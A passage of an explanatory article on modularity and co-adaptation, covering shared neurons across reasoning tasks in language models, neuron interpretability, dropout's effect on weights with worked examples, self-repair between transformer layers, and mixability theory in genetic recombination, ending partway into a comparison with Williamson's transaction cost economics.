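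### Do the tasks only share words?

Tasks from the same domain use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to such words could produce the same overlaps without doing any of the reasoning.

To test for this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, first by their shared neurons and then by the similarity of their prompts. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of the prompts' meaning and 0.12 for simple word counts. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, under all four measures of similarity.

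They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 gave the right answer to both prompts in a pair 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. If shared vocabulary were enough to produce the pattern, it should appear in GPT-2 too, because GPT-2 can also represent the meanings of these words.

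The comparison doesn't show that modules make a model better at reasoning. If a model's answer doesn't change between the two prompts, the method has little reasoning to locate. GPT-2 also differs from the six larger models in size, training data and methods, so ability isn't the only possible cause of the result.

The vocabulary controls are also incomplete because they compare prompts but not answers. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution at the last position before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Neurons that help to choose between numbers would count as important for all nine, even if the calculations happened elsewhere. Shared answer types could account for part of the overlap, but not all of it, since the tasks within a domain don't all have the same type of answer.

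### What this means for explanations based on cost

Han and colleagues argue that language models can't have developed a division of labour to save energy. Nothing in their training penalises active neurons, and running the model takes the same amount of computation however many neurons are active. Saving energy is therefore not necessary for a division of labour. It may still contribute to specialised regions in the brain, where neural activity takes a lot of energy and less is used if only a few neurons are active in any given task.

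The argument doesn't apply in the same way to the penalty on connections that Clune and colleagues studied, because their main result was about wiring, which Han and colleagues didn't measure. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning in the same middle and late layers, but they didn't test whether neurons of each kind connect mainly to each other. Varied tasks may be enough to divide the work, while separate wiring may require a penalty on connections. The sparsity penalty used by Shi and colleagues also made functions more separate, so a penalty can strengthen a division that would exist without it.

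Language model training usually includes a small penalty on squared weights. This seems unlikely to be the cause, because in the experiments described earlier this kind of penalty produced either no modules or weaker ones than a penalty on absolute weights did.

Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference, which separate neurons would avoid. A sentence near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once. If the same neurons handled all of these, their signals could become mixed up. During learning, a change that improved the model's physics might also damage its grammar.

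This is plausible, but no experiment in the study varies the amount of interference. Bullinaria's results with small networks are a reason for caution. When trained with cross-entropy, which is also the standard error measure for language models, these networks learned faster if the tasks shared all their units, so interference was not always strong enough to make separation worthwhile.

Another possibility is that language models specialise because they are short of neurons. Béna and Goodman's groups specialised when they were too small to do everything, and even a language model with more than a million neurons may be small compared with everything it has to learn. One might then expect smaller models to be more modular, but the six models don't follow that pattern. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the model with 24 billion weights, 4.8 and 5.9 in the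 two with 32 billion, 3.5 and 4.1 in those with 70 and 72 billion, and 4.3 in the largest. However, the models come from four different families, so differences in their data and training could hide a trend.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Until recently, many researchers thought that most neurons had many unrelated functions, which would make it hard to disable one ability without damaging others. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore often trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's activity down into simpler features.

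Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description using ordinary neurons can be as sparse as one using a sparse autoencoder's features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activity count separately, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

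*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides technical support for Cammarata's essay. In one language model, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each piece of text, and the prediction error rose by just 2.9%. But inneratom-ai tested 23 models with the same limit on the rise in error and found that larger models need more neurons. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a person following a large model's computation would have to consider far more of them.

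The choice of test data also matters, because a neuron that has one function on ordinary text might have another in situations the tests didn't include. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, is active for a question about a password-cracking tool, whose answer is John the Ripper, and for one about the Bible, whose answer is the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely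 in both cases, though it would seem to have two jobs if judged only by these inputs.

A neuron like this has one function but isn't specific to one subject, so disabling it could affect answers about both computer security and religion. One piece of knowledge also usually depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap typically had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Single-purpose neurons make modules easier to find, but whether they form modules depends on which neurons work together.

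Saha and colleagues couldn't separate grammar from meaning in the largest version of GPT-2 by regrouping units. Scores for regrouping were close to zero, while rotation separated the two clearly. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence from single neurons, because the units were the numbers in a layer's overall output rather than the neurons of the fully connected layers. Each neuron can add to many of those numbers at once, so neurons with clearly separate functions can produce an output in which every number mixes several functions. Grammar and meaning are also closely linked in any sentence, and may be harder to separate than language and arithmetic.

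## Co-adaptation between units and the effect of dropout

A unit with one clear function may still be useful only because of what other units do. Ordinary training encourages this dependence because it adjusts each weight to reduce the error that remains after all the other units have contributed.

Suppose a single output unit computes *O* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and should produce the target *t*. Under squared error, gradient descent changes each weight *w*ᵢ in proportion to (*t* − *O*)*x*ᵢ. The error *t* − *O* depends on all the inputs and their weights, so each weight's change depends on every other weight.

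Suppose a linear unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with starting weights of 10 and 0 and a target output of 1. The output is 9 too high, so training lowers both weights at the same rate until they add up to 1, at 5.5 and −4.5. The second weight is negative only because the first was too large. Without the first input, the unit would output −4.5 instead of 1.

The fit also depends on the inputs staying equal. If they change to 1 and 0.9, the output rises to 1.45, whereas weights of ½ and ½ would give 0.95. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in large networks. When training data are limited, many settings of the weights fit the data almost perfectly, but nearly all of these settings do worse on new data because the units have been tuned to work together on the training examples.

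### How dropout works

Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout to prevent this. In its original form it has four steps:

1. For each training example, switch off each middle unit with probability one half.
2. Run the example through the remaining units and calculate the weight changes for this reduced network.
3. Bring all the units back and make a new random choice for the next example.
4. After training, keep all the units on but halve their outgoing weights, because twice as many units are now active.

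With a dropout rate of 0.5, a unit that depends on one particular partner must work without it in half of the training examples. If it depends on five partners, all five are present in only one example in 32 on average. Training therefore favours units that are useful in many different combinations. Hinton and colleagues compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which also breaks up sets of co-adapted genes.

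Dropout can also be viewed as a way to average many networks with little computation. A network with *N* hidden units contains 2^*N* reduced networks, all sharing the same weights. If the network has one hidden layer and a softmax output, halving the hidden units' outgoing weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the reduced networks' predictions, rescaled to sum to 1.

On the standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and randomly removing 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. But these networks also had a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights, so dropout may not explain the whole improvement. A cleaner comparison used a network that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had partly trained for an earlier paper. Finishing its training in the ordinary way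 gave 118 errors, and finishing it with dropout and no limit on the weights gave 92.

Dropout reduces errors, but that alone doesn't show that it works by reducing co-adaptation. For more direct evidence, Hinton and colleagues displayed the incoming weights of 100 first-layer units as images. The weights looked like pen strokes when the network was trained with dropout and were hard to interpret when it wasn't. Hinton and colleagues take this as confirmation that dropout made the units less co-adapted. The images fit that explanation, but they show units one at a time and don't measure how much any unit's usefulness depends on the others.

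### What dropout adds to the error

The two-input example shows what dropout penalises. We assume that dropout applies to the inputs and that the inputs it keeps are doubled during training, which has the same effect as halving the weights afterwards. The first three pairs of weights in the table all give the correct output of 1 when dropout is off.

| Weights | Output, both kept | First only | Second only | Neither | Average squared error |
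|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (10, −9) | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 | 181 |
| (⅓, ⅓) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

For the first three, the average error is the sum of the squared weights, such as 100 + 81 = 181. To derive the general formula, let *p* be the probability of keeping an input, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if input *i* is kept and 0 otherwise. The output is then Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*m*ᵢ/*p*. Its average is the ordinary output, Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, because *m*ᵢ/*p* averages 1. The variance of *m*ᵢ/*p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*p*² = (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the variances of the separate terms add up because the inputs are dropped independently. An average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance:

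(*t* − Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)² + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) Σ *w*ᵢ²*x*ᵢ²

*Continuous Dropout* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent formula for the version of dropout that scales the weights after training. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1 when *p* = ½ but only 1/9 when *p* = 0.9, so dropping a tenth of the units exerts a much weaker pressure than dropping half.

The best weights under the whole formula are (⅓, ⅓). They make the output without dropout ⅔ instead of 1, which adds a constant error but reduces the variation. With *n* such inputs, each weight is 1/(*n* + 1) and the output is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.91 for ten inputs. Dropout therefore reduces accuracy less when more inputs carry the same information.

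The added term has no products of two different weights, so it is the same for (10, −9) as for (10, 9). Shen and colleagues argue from a similar formula that ordinary dropout does little to prevent co-adaptation between units in the same layer. In this example, however, dropout does prevent co-adaptation, indirectly, by penalising large weights. If the output has to be 1, weights that partly cancel each other must be larger than weights that both contribute positively.

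Dropout can spread work across units without making a network more modular. In a small network that maps the input (1, 1) to the output (1, 1), dropout on the inputs acts like a penalty on squared weights. Discouraging co-adaptation therefore favours the tangled version, in which each output depends on both inputs.

### Networks that prepare for missing inputs

The formula covers a single linear unit, and deeper networks can respond to dropout in other ways. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied networks of ReLU units on a task with two examples, one in which all the inputs and the target are 0 and one in which they are all 1. A network can fit both examples exactly by outputting a suitable multiple of the sum of its inputs, so it doesn't need negative weights. Yet they proved that every network that minimises the average error under dropout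 has negative weights, provided that the layers are wide enough and there are either two inputs or more than 18.

With two inputs, their construction uses pairs of middle units:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

If dropout keeps both inputs and doubles them, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 0. If it removes the second input, these values stay the same. If it removes the first, *h*₁ falls to 0 and *h*₂ rises to 2, because the negative weight keeps *h*₂ at 0 unless the first input is missing. The total is 2 in all three cases, while a plain sum of the inputs would vary between 2 and 4. Because dropout also removes middle units, the network contains many copies of the pair.

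When both inputs are missing, no network can distinguish the examples. A target of 0 is then four times as likely as a target of 1, so the best output is 0.2, and this unavoidable uncertainty contributes 0.1 to the average error. With enough copies, the construction's error gets as close to 0.1 as desired. Networks without negative weights can't get below 0.125, because their second input raises the output at least as much when the first is present as when it is absent. If one input alone produces roughly the right answer, both together must therefore produce an output that is too high.

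These results concern the best possible weights, which training may not reach. Helmbold and Long therefore trained 1,000 pairs of networks, using dropout on one network in each pair and starting both from identical weights. The networks had five inputs and layers of 50 units. The effect appeared in practice, but far from universally. The dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338, and the same number in 78.

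Helmbold and Long say that such negative weights are arguably co-adaptation. A negative weight alone is weak evidence of this, since a unit may need one to detect something useful. But this pair of units does seem co-adapted. The weight of −1 in *h*₂ makes sense only because *h*₁ responds to the same input, and if *h*₁ is removed while both inputs are present, the pair outputs nothing.

This differs from the weights 10 and −9, which fail badly when either input is missing. The pair is fitted together so that a missing input does no harm, and the many copies limit the damage from a missing middle unit. Dropout thus discourages units from depending on partners that may be dropped, but it can favor units that compensate when a partner is missing.

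### Independence, redundancy and modularity

Reducing co-adaptation can mean making units independent, so that each is useful regardless of which others are present, or making them redundant, so that others carry the same information and can partly replace them. Neither requires modularity, in which units form separate groups.

The network that copies two inputs through middle units can have these properties in different combinations. The table assumes that the inputs are independent and that each has an average square of 1, so a network that always outputs zero has an average error of 2. In the designs with duplicates, each middle unit appears twice, with its outgoing weights halved.

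| Design | Middle units | Average squared error after losing one | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tangle from the first section | 2 | 10 | No |
| One wire per input | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Weights of ±0.71 throughout | 2 | 1 | No |
| One wire per input, duplicated | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Weights of ±0.71, duplicated | 4 | 0.25 | No |

In the first design, removing one middle unit does five times as much harm as removing both, so the units are strongly co-adapted. The second and third designs have independent units, each of which halves the error by itself, and the last two designs are also redundant. But within each of these two pairs, one design has modules and the other is fully connected.

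When dropout switches off middle units half the time, the error it adds is the sum of these losses over all the middle units. This added error is 20 for the first design, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the last two. Dropout therefore strongly discourages the first design and rewards duplicates, but it doesn't favour modules in this linear network. It can favour them when the units are nonlinear. In the noise experiments described earlier, where each output was a curved function of one input, dropout produced modular wiring.

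### Why dropout might raise clusterability

These distinctions bear on the surprising result that dropout made image classifiers more clusterable. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout when the dataset and pruning were the same.

*Clustering units in neural networks* suggests that redundancy is the explanation. The researchers had also expected dropout to lower modularity. They trained 270 networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of dropout, L1 and L2, then calculated *Q* from how similarly the units in a layer behaved. Dropout raised *Q* more than either penalty. The number of clusters hardly changed, but units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could supply the information when another was off. The study concludes that this effect has little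 to do with modules in the ordinary sense. It was clearest when similarity was measured by how units responded to inputs, and weaker when it was measured by how they influenced the output.

That study measured behaviour, but copies of units could also affect the wiring score that Filan and colleagues used. Suppose units A and B in one layer connect to C and D in the next. A–C and B–D have weight 3, and A–D and B–C have weight 1. Dividing the units into {A, C} and {B, D} gives an n-cut of 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. A third of the possible arrangements of the four weights have an n-cut this low. Replacing each unit with ten copies and dividing the weights by ten changes neither the function the network computes nor its n-cut. But there are now 400 connections, and randomly shuffling their weights will almost never give an n-cut as low, so duplication alone makes the network look far more modular than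 chance.

In this example, copies change the comparison with shuffled networks but not the n-cut itself, whereas dropout lowered both in the digit classifiers. A real layer has a fixed number of units, so more copies mean fewer distinct units, which may be easier to divide into groups. Or dropout may separate signals in these classifiers, as it did in the noise experiments, and that would be real modularity.

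The two explanations make different predictions. If copies are responsible, merging units that behave alike should remove most of dropout's advantage over ordinary training. If dropout separates signals, the advantage should remain after the merge, and disabling a cluster should harm a narrower set of abilities than in networks trained without dropout. None of these studies reports such a test.

### Self-repair in language models

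Dropout may encourage a network to develop backups, because it trains the network to work with parts missing, but it does not seem to be necessary for them. Researchers who found backup attention heads in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, suggested dropout as the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

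Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each layer directly adds to the score of the highest-scoring word. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the later layers' contributions changed.

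In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

Some of this compensation came from layers that had been lowering the score. Suppose an early layer adds 10 to a word's score and a later one subtracts 7 in response, for a net effect of 3. Disabling the early layer removes the 10, but the later layer also stops subtracting 7, so the score falls by only 3 even though no backup replaced the early layer's contribution. The later layer's response is co-adapted in the original sense, because it is useful only when the early layer is present.

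In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They found self-repair throughout, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes disabling a head even improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from a normalisation step that divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so this step amplifies everything that remains, without any need for backups or learned corrections.

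To explain the rest, Rushing and Nanda suggest that the running total is a provisional answer and that many layers act to reduce its remaining error. If one head doesn't make its correction, the error stays in the total, and a later head can respond to it. They also mention evidence against this as a general account. For example, induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favor backups as dropout does, but they didn't test this. Self-repair also makes modules harder to find by ablation.

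Corrections between layers are common in intact models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both are equally large, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added. When the researchers strengthened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, so the correction is a response to that output. The pattern appeared only later in training, which suggests that the layers learned to fit each other.

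The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because both include dropout. This fits the original argument for dropout, since a layer should make fewer errors if the next layer can't be relied on to correct them. But these families also differ from the others in other ways, and nobody has trained the same model with and without dropout to see whether dropout removes the corrections.

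### How much dropout large models use

Dropout has become less common as language models have grown. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how the rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, while the developers of later models such as LLaMA report no dropout. This is mainly because large models are usually trained on each piece of text only once during pretraining, so they have little chance to overfit it.

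One study tested whether dropout still helps in that situation by training BERT and two other language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

Liu, Bauer and Manning then tried to change individual facts in the BERT models. One editing method worked slightly better on models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, and that an edit has to change them all. This matches the near-copies in the digit networks, but they didn't look for the copies directly.

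The case against dropout is weaker when a model has to train on the same text many times, which may become more common as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for the resulting overfitting. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got most of their improvement from a much stronger penalty on squared weights. Adding a training objective that hides random input words improved the results further, by about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Like Hinton and colleagues' removal of random pixels, hiding words stops a model from relying on any one part of its input. But it leaves all the internal units switched on, so it doesn't directly prevent them from depending on each other.

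## Genetic recombination and co-adapted genes

Hinton and colleagues end their paper on dropout by comparing it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of co-adapted genes. Suppose an organism has a single copy of every gene and takes each one at random from either parent. The chance that ten particular genes all come from the same parent is then 1 in 512. If dropout removes each unit with probability one half, the chance that nine particular partners of a unit are all present is also 1 in 512.

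Hinton and colleagues expect co-adaptation to persist, but in small sets of genes, which are in effect modules. They suggest that organisms are more robust if they can perform a function in several alternative ways, each using a small co-adapted set, even if one large set would perform it slightly better. Evolution is then less likely to reach a dead end where any improvement requires many coordinated changes.

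### Variants that do well with many partners

The idea comes from mixability theory, which Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed in 2008. They argued that when sex breaks up good gene combinations, selection shifts towards gene variants that perform well with many different partners, an ability they call mixability. Biologists had usually treated the loss of good combinations as a problem that some other benefit of sex had to outweigh.

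The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* illustrates the theory with two genes, A and B, each with three variants. The table gives the fitness of each combination, meaning how many offspring it produces.

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B₂ | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B₃ | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |

Without sex, offspring are copies of their parent, so A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ take over. Suppose instead that all partners are reshuffled every generation and all variants start equally common. If *z* is the share of A₃, which is also the share of B₃, then A₁ and A₂ have an average fitness of 4 and A₃ has 4 + 2*z*. A₃ gains every generation until the whole population is A₃B₃, with a fitness of 6 rather than 7.

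*Sex as an Algorithm* points out that the starting shares matter, because selection weights each partner by how common it is. If A₁ and B₁ each start at one half and the other variants at one quarter, A₁ has an average fitness of 4.75 and A₃ only 4.5, so A₁ becomes more common instead.

The outcome also depends on how quickly sex reshuffles genes. Even when two genes are on different chromosomes, half of all children inherit both from the same parent. With fitness differences as large as 7 to 1, this is enough to preserve the best combinations. If all nine combinations start with equal shares, A₃ rises from 33% to 37% in two generations and then declines. The Simons Foundation's statement that A₃ and B₃ prevail under sex therefore doesn't hold for these fitness values, but it does hold if we add 100 to each, which makes the differences small compared with the total.

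### Effects of single genes, pairs and larger sets

*Sex, mixability, and modularity*, which Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues published in 2010, extends the theory from single genes to groups of genes. For two genes, they write fitness as

*F*(AᵢBⱼ) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

and choose the values of *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared *ε* terms as small as possible. The mixability of the combination is *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is what depends on this particular pairing. In the table above, A₁B₁ has a mixability of 3.8 and an *ε* of 3.2, while A₃B₃ has 5.1 and 0.9.

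With three genes there are also terms for pairs:

*F*(AᵢBⱼCₖ) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ₖ + *r*ᵢⱼ + *s*ⱼₖ + *t*ᵢₖ + *ε*ᵢⱼₖ

The measure *M*₁ adds up the effects of single genes, *M*₂ also includes the effects of pairs, and *M*₃ is the full fitness. Suppose three genes, A, B and C, each have two variants. The fitness of a combination is 1, plus 0.2 if the variants of A and B match, plus 0.1 if C has its better variant. A combination with both bonuses has a fitness of 1.3. Its *M*₁ is 1.2, because neither A nor B has an effect alone, but its *M*₂ is 1.3. A and B therefore form a module of two genes, and C is a module by itself.

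The study assigned a fitness to every possible genotype (an individual's complete combination of variants) and simulated populations over generations, with and without recombination. Recombination favoured small sets of genes with effects of their own, while its absence favoured whole genotypes. The Simons Foundation reports that the advantage of sex became less clear for measures close to the full fitness. Livnat attributes this to the measures being coarse. *M*₄, for example, also includes the effects of every single gene, pair and triple.

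Each genotype's fitness was fixed in advance, so selection could favour variants that happened to work independently but couldn't change how the genes interacted. The simulations therefore show that recombination favours modular behaviour where it already exists, but not that it makes a non-modular genome modular.

### How reshuffling sets the size of the unit

The 2010 study also varied linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes on a chromosome to be inherited together. Two genes came to act as a single unit of selection when recombination between them became rarer, and as separate units again when it became more frequent.

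Whether a pair of co-adapted gene variants spreads depends on its fitness advantage and how often recombination splits it. Suppose a rare pair has 1 + *s* times the average fitness, but neither variant helps without the other. If recombination splits the pair with probability *r*, the number of intact copies grows by a factor of roughly (1 + *s*)(1 − *r*) per generation. The pair spreads as a unit if this factor is above 1, which requires *s* > *r*/(1 − *r*). An advantage of 10% is enough if *r* is below about 9%. With free recombination, *r* is ½ and the pair would have to be more than twice as fit as average.

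The same reasoning applies to longer blocks of genes. If recombination has a 0.1% chance of causing a break between any two neighbouring genes, a block with a 5% advantage can hold together across about 50 gaps, but if the chance is 1%, it can span only about five. The recombination rate therefore limits the size of a co-adapted module.

In *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, Neher and Shraiman (2009) found a similar effect with a different model. They simulated populations of 500 to a million individuals with 25 to 200 interacting genes. In one version, a fraction *r* of offspring came from mating and the rest were copies of one parent. A genotype whose combination of genes gives it an advantage *E* over the average multiplies at a rate of about *E* − *r*, so it can spread despite recombination if *E* is larger than *r*.

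In a population of 500 where these advantages had a standard deviation of 0.07, groups of identical genotypes took over at *r* = 0.1 but not at *r* = 0.4. This is consistent with the advantage of a combination three standard deviations above average, about one in 740, which is 0.21 and so lies between the two values of *r*. The change from selection on whole genotypes to selection on single variants was abrupt, and it became sharper with more genes. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) explains that if genes don't interact, selection acts on single variants even when recombination is rare.

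In another version, Neher and Shraiman placed the genes along one chromosome. A third outcome, between the other two, appeared only when interacting genes were close together. Blocks of cooperating variants then stayed together, although more recombination broke up these blocks as well. Co-adapted genes can therefore form one integrated whole, separate modules or no lasting groups, depending on how often they recombine.

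*Sex as an Algorithm* describes how, when fitness differences are very small, each gene variant's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to its average performance with the current variants of other genes. Computer scientists call this rule the multiplicative weights update algorithm. A published commentary objected that asexual populations follow the same rule. *Sex as an Algorithm* replies that the rule applies to whole genotypes without sex, but to the variants of each gene with sex. Both sides accept that sex changes the unit the rule applies to, but they disagree about how remarkable the rule is.

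Even modules that already exist may need recombination to evolve independently. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, modelled organisms with two traits, each controlled by its own chromosome. Without recombination, an individual with a better first trait and one with a better second trait can't combine their improvements, so their descendants compete. If one module offers much larger gains, the other can stall even though useful mutations are available. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which *E. coli* sometimes failed to repair its defective protein-making machinery for this reason. In their model the stall is temporary, because the leading module runs short of useful mutations and the two eventually improve at the same rate. Their calculations for free recombination treat the two modules as evolving independently.

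### Predicting performance with new partners

A good mixer should also do well in combinations that don't exist yet. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested this with 12 genes of two variants each, giving 4,096 possible genotypes. They assigned the genotypes random fitnesses, then adjusted these so that one variant of the first gene, the better mixer, had a higher average fitness than the other across all genotypes. The population of 2,000 started as two clones with opposite variants of every gene. The table shows how often, over 100 trials, the better mixer gained more than its rival in one generation.

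| Advantage in average fitness | No recombination | Free recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 52% | 60% |
| 4.7% | 56% | 82% |
| 11.1% | 64% | 99% |

Without recombination, each variant occurs in only one genotype, so its success depends on a single random fitness value. These values had a standard deviation of 0.15, while an 11.1% advantage was only about 0.07, so the variant that performed worse on average across genotypes often won. With recombination, each variant occurs in many genotypes, and the random differences in fitness mostly average out. Larger populations improved the result only when there was recombination.

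Vasylenko and colleagues also varied the number of genes from 2 to 20, starting from a well-mixed population. The better mixer won about as often with many genes as with few, although 2,000 individuals can carry only a tiny fraction of the roughly one million genotypes possible with 20 genes. Dropout is similarly meant to produce units that remain useful on new data. The genetic result applies to new combinations of existing variants, but not to variants that mutation has yet to create.

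It also depends on the advantage that the researchers built in. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that if fitness were completely random, a variant's performance with some partners would not predict its performance with others. Variants' average fitnesses would also become nearly equal in large genomes. For example, if fitnesses are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a variant's average has a standard deviation of 0.14 over 4 sets of partners but only 0.009 over 1,024. Mixability can therefore matter in real genomes only if genes interact in a structured way.

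### Where the comparison with dropout fails

Livnat and colleagues found that selection for mixability operates during the evolutionary transient, the period before a population settles into its final state. Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman later derived the effect mathematically for one simple case in *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability*. They argue that the transient is what matters in nature, because the environment usually changes before a population settles.

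Recombination discourages co-adaptation only between gene variants that are still competing. In a constant environment this effect must fade, because reshuffling makes no difference once everyone has the same variants. If all individuals carry B₁, every child inherits it, so variants of A can depend on it completely. Dropout, by contrast, keeps removing units at random until training ends, so no unit can ever depend completely on another.

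Ordinary dropout also has no counterpart to linkage, because it switches off each unit independently. Switching off whole groups of units together would be a closer match, because units could then depend on others in their own group but not on those in other groups. The competition method of Rossigneux and Haroun, which switches off the losing groups, comes close to this.

### What keeps genes recombining

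The rate of recombination can evolve, and co-adaptation tends to lower it. If an individual has a good combination of genes, a mutation that reduces recombination keeps the combination together and spreads with it. In *The evolutionary advantage of fitness‐dependent recombination in diploids*, the best constant rate was always zero when two variants together had a higher fitness than their separate effects would predict, and often zero when they had a lower one. Co-adapted genes would therefore tend to become a single inherited unit unless something else maintained recombination.

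Populations may keep recombination because some of it helps them find better combinations of genes. In Neher and Shraiman's simulations, large populations reached the highest fitness when recombination was just too rare to break up the best genotypes. Without recombination, they could never do better than the best genotype they started with. In *Alleles versus genotypes*, Neher suggests that natural selection might tune the recombination rate to balance these effects.

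Vasylenko, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Sex*, list several other explanations of sex, including that it brings together useful mutations from different individuals, recreates genotypes free of harmful mutations, and produces rare genotypes that parasites aren't adapted to. Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, found support for the first of these in rotifers, tiny aquatic animals. They took populations that had adapted to two different environments and exposed them to a combination of both. Early adaptation came mainly from bringing together useful variants of different genes.

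That experiment doesn't rule out selection for mixability, since several effects can operate at once. But mixability theory doesn't explain why sex survives in the short term despite its disadvantages, a question Livnat describes as important and unsolved. If one of the other benefits of sex keeps recombination frequent, selection for mixability could follow as a side effect.

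## Whether co-adapted parts behave like specific assets

Recombination limits how many co-adapted genes can stay together, because it splits large sets more often than small ones. Companies similarly have to decide which parts of production to keep together, as when a car maker chooses between making its own door panels and buying them. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that this choice depends largely on how closely the car maker's equipment and the supplier's fit each other.

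### Why firms merge

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, distinguishes generic assets from specific ones. A generic asset, such as a delivery van, keeps most of its value when it goes to another owner. A specific asset loses much of its value when its use or user changes. It might be a press built for one car's doors, a factory beside its only customer, or skills that are useful at only one company. The argument has five steps:

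1. Before anyone invests, a buyer can choose among many suppliers.
2. Once a supplier has bought a specific asset, the two depend on each other. The supplier has no equally good customer, and the buyer has no equally good source.
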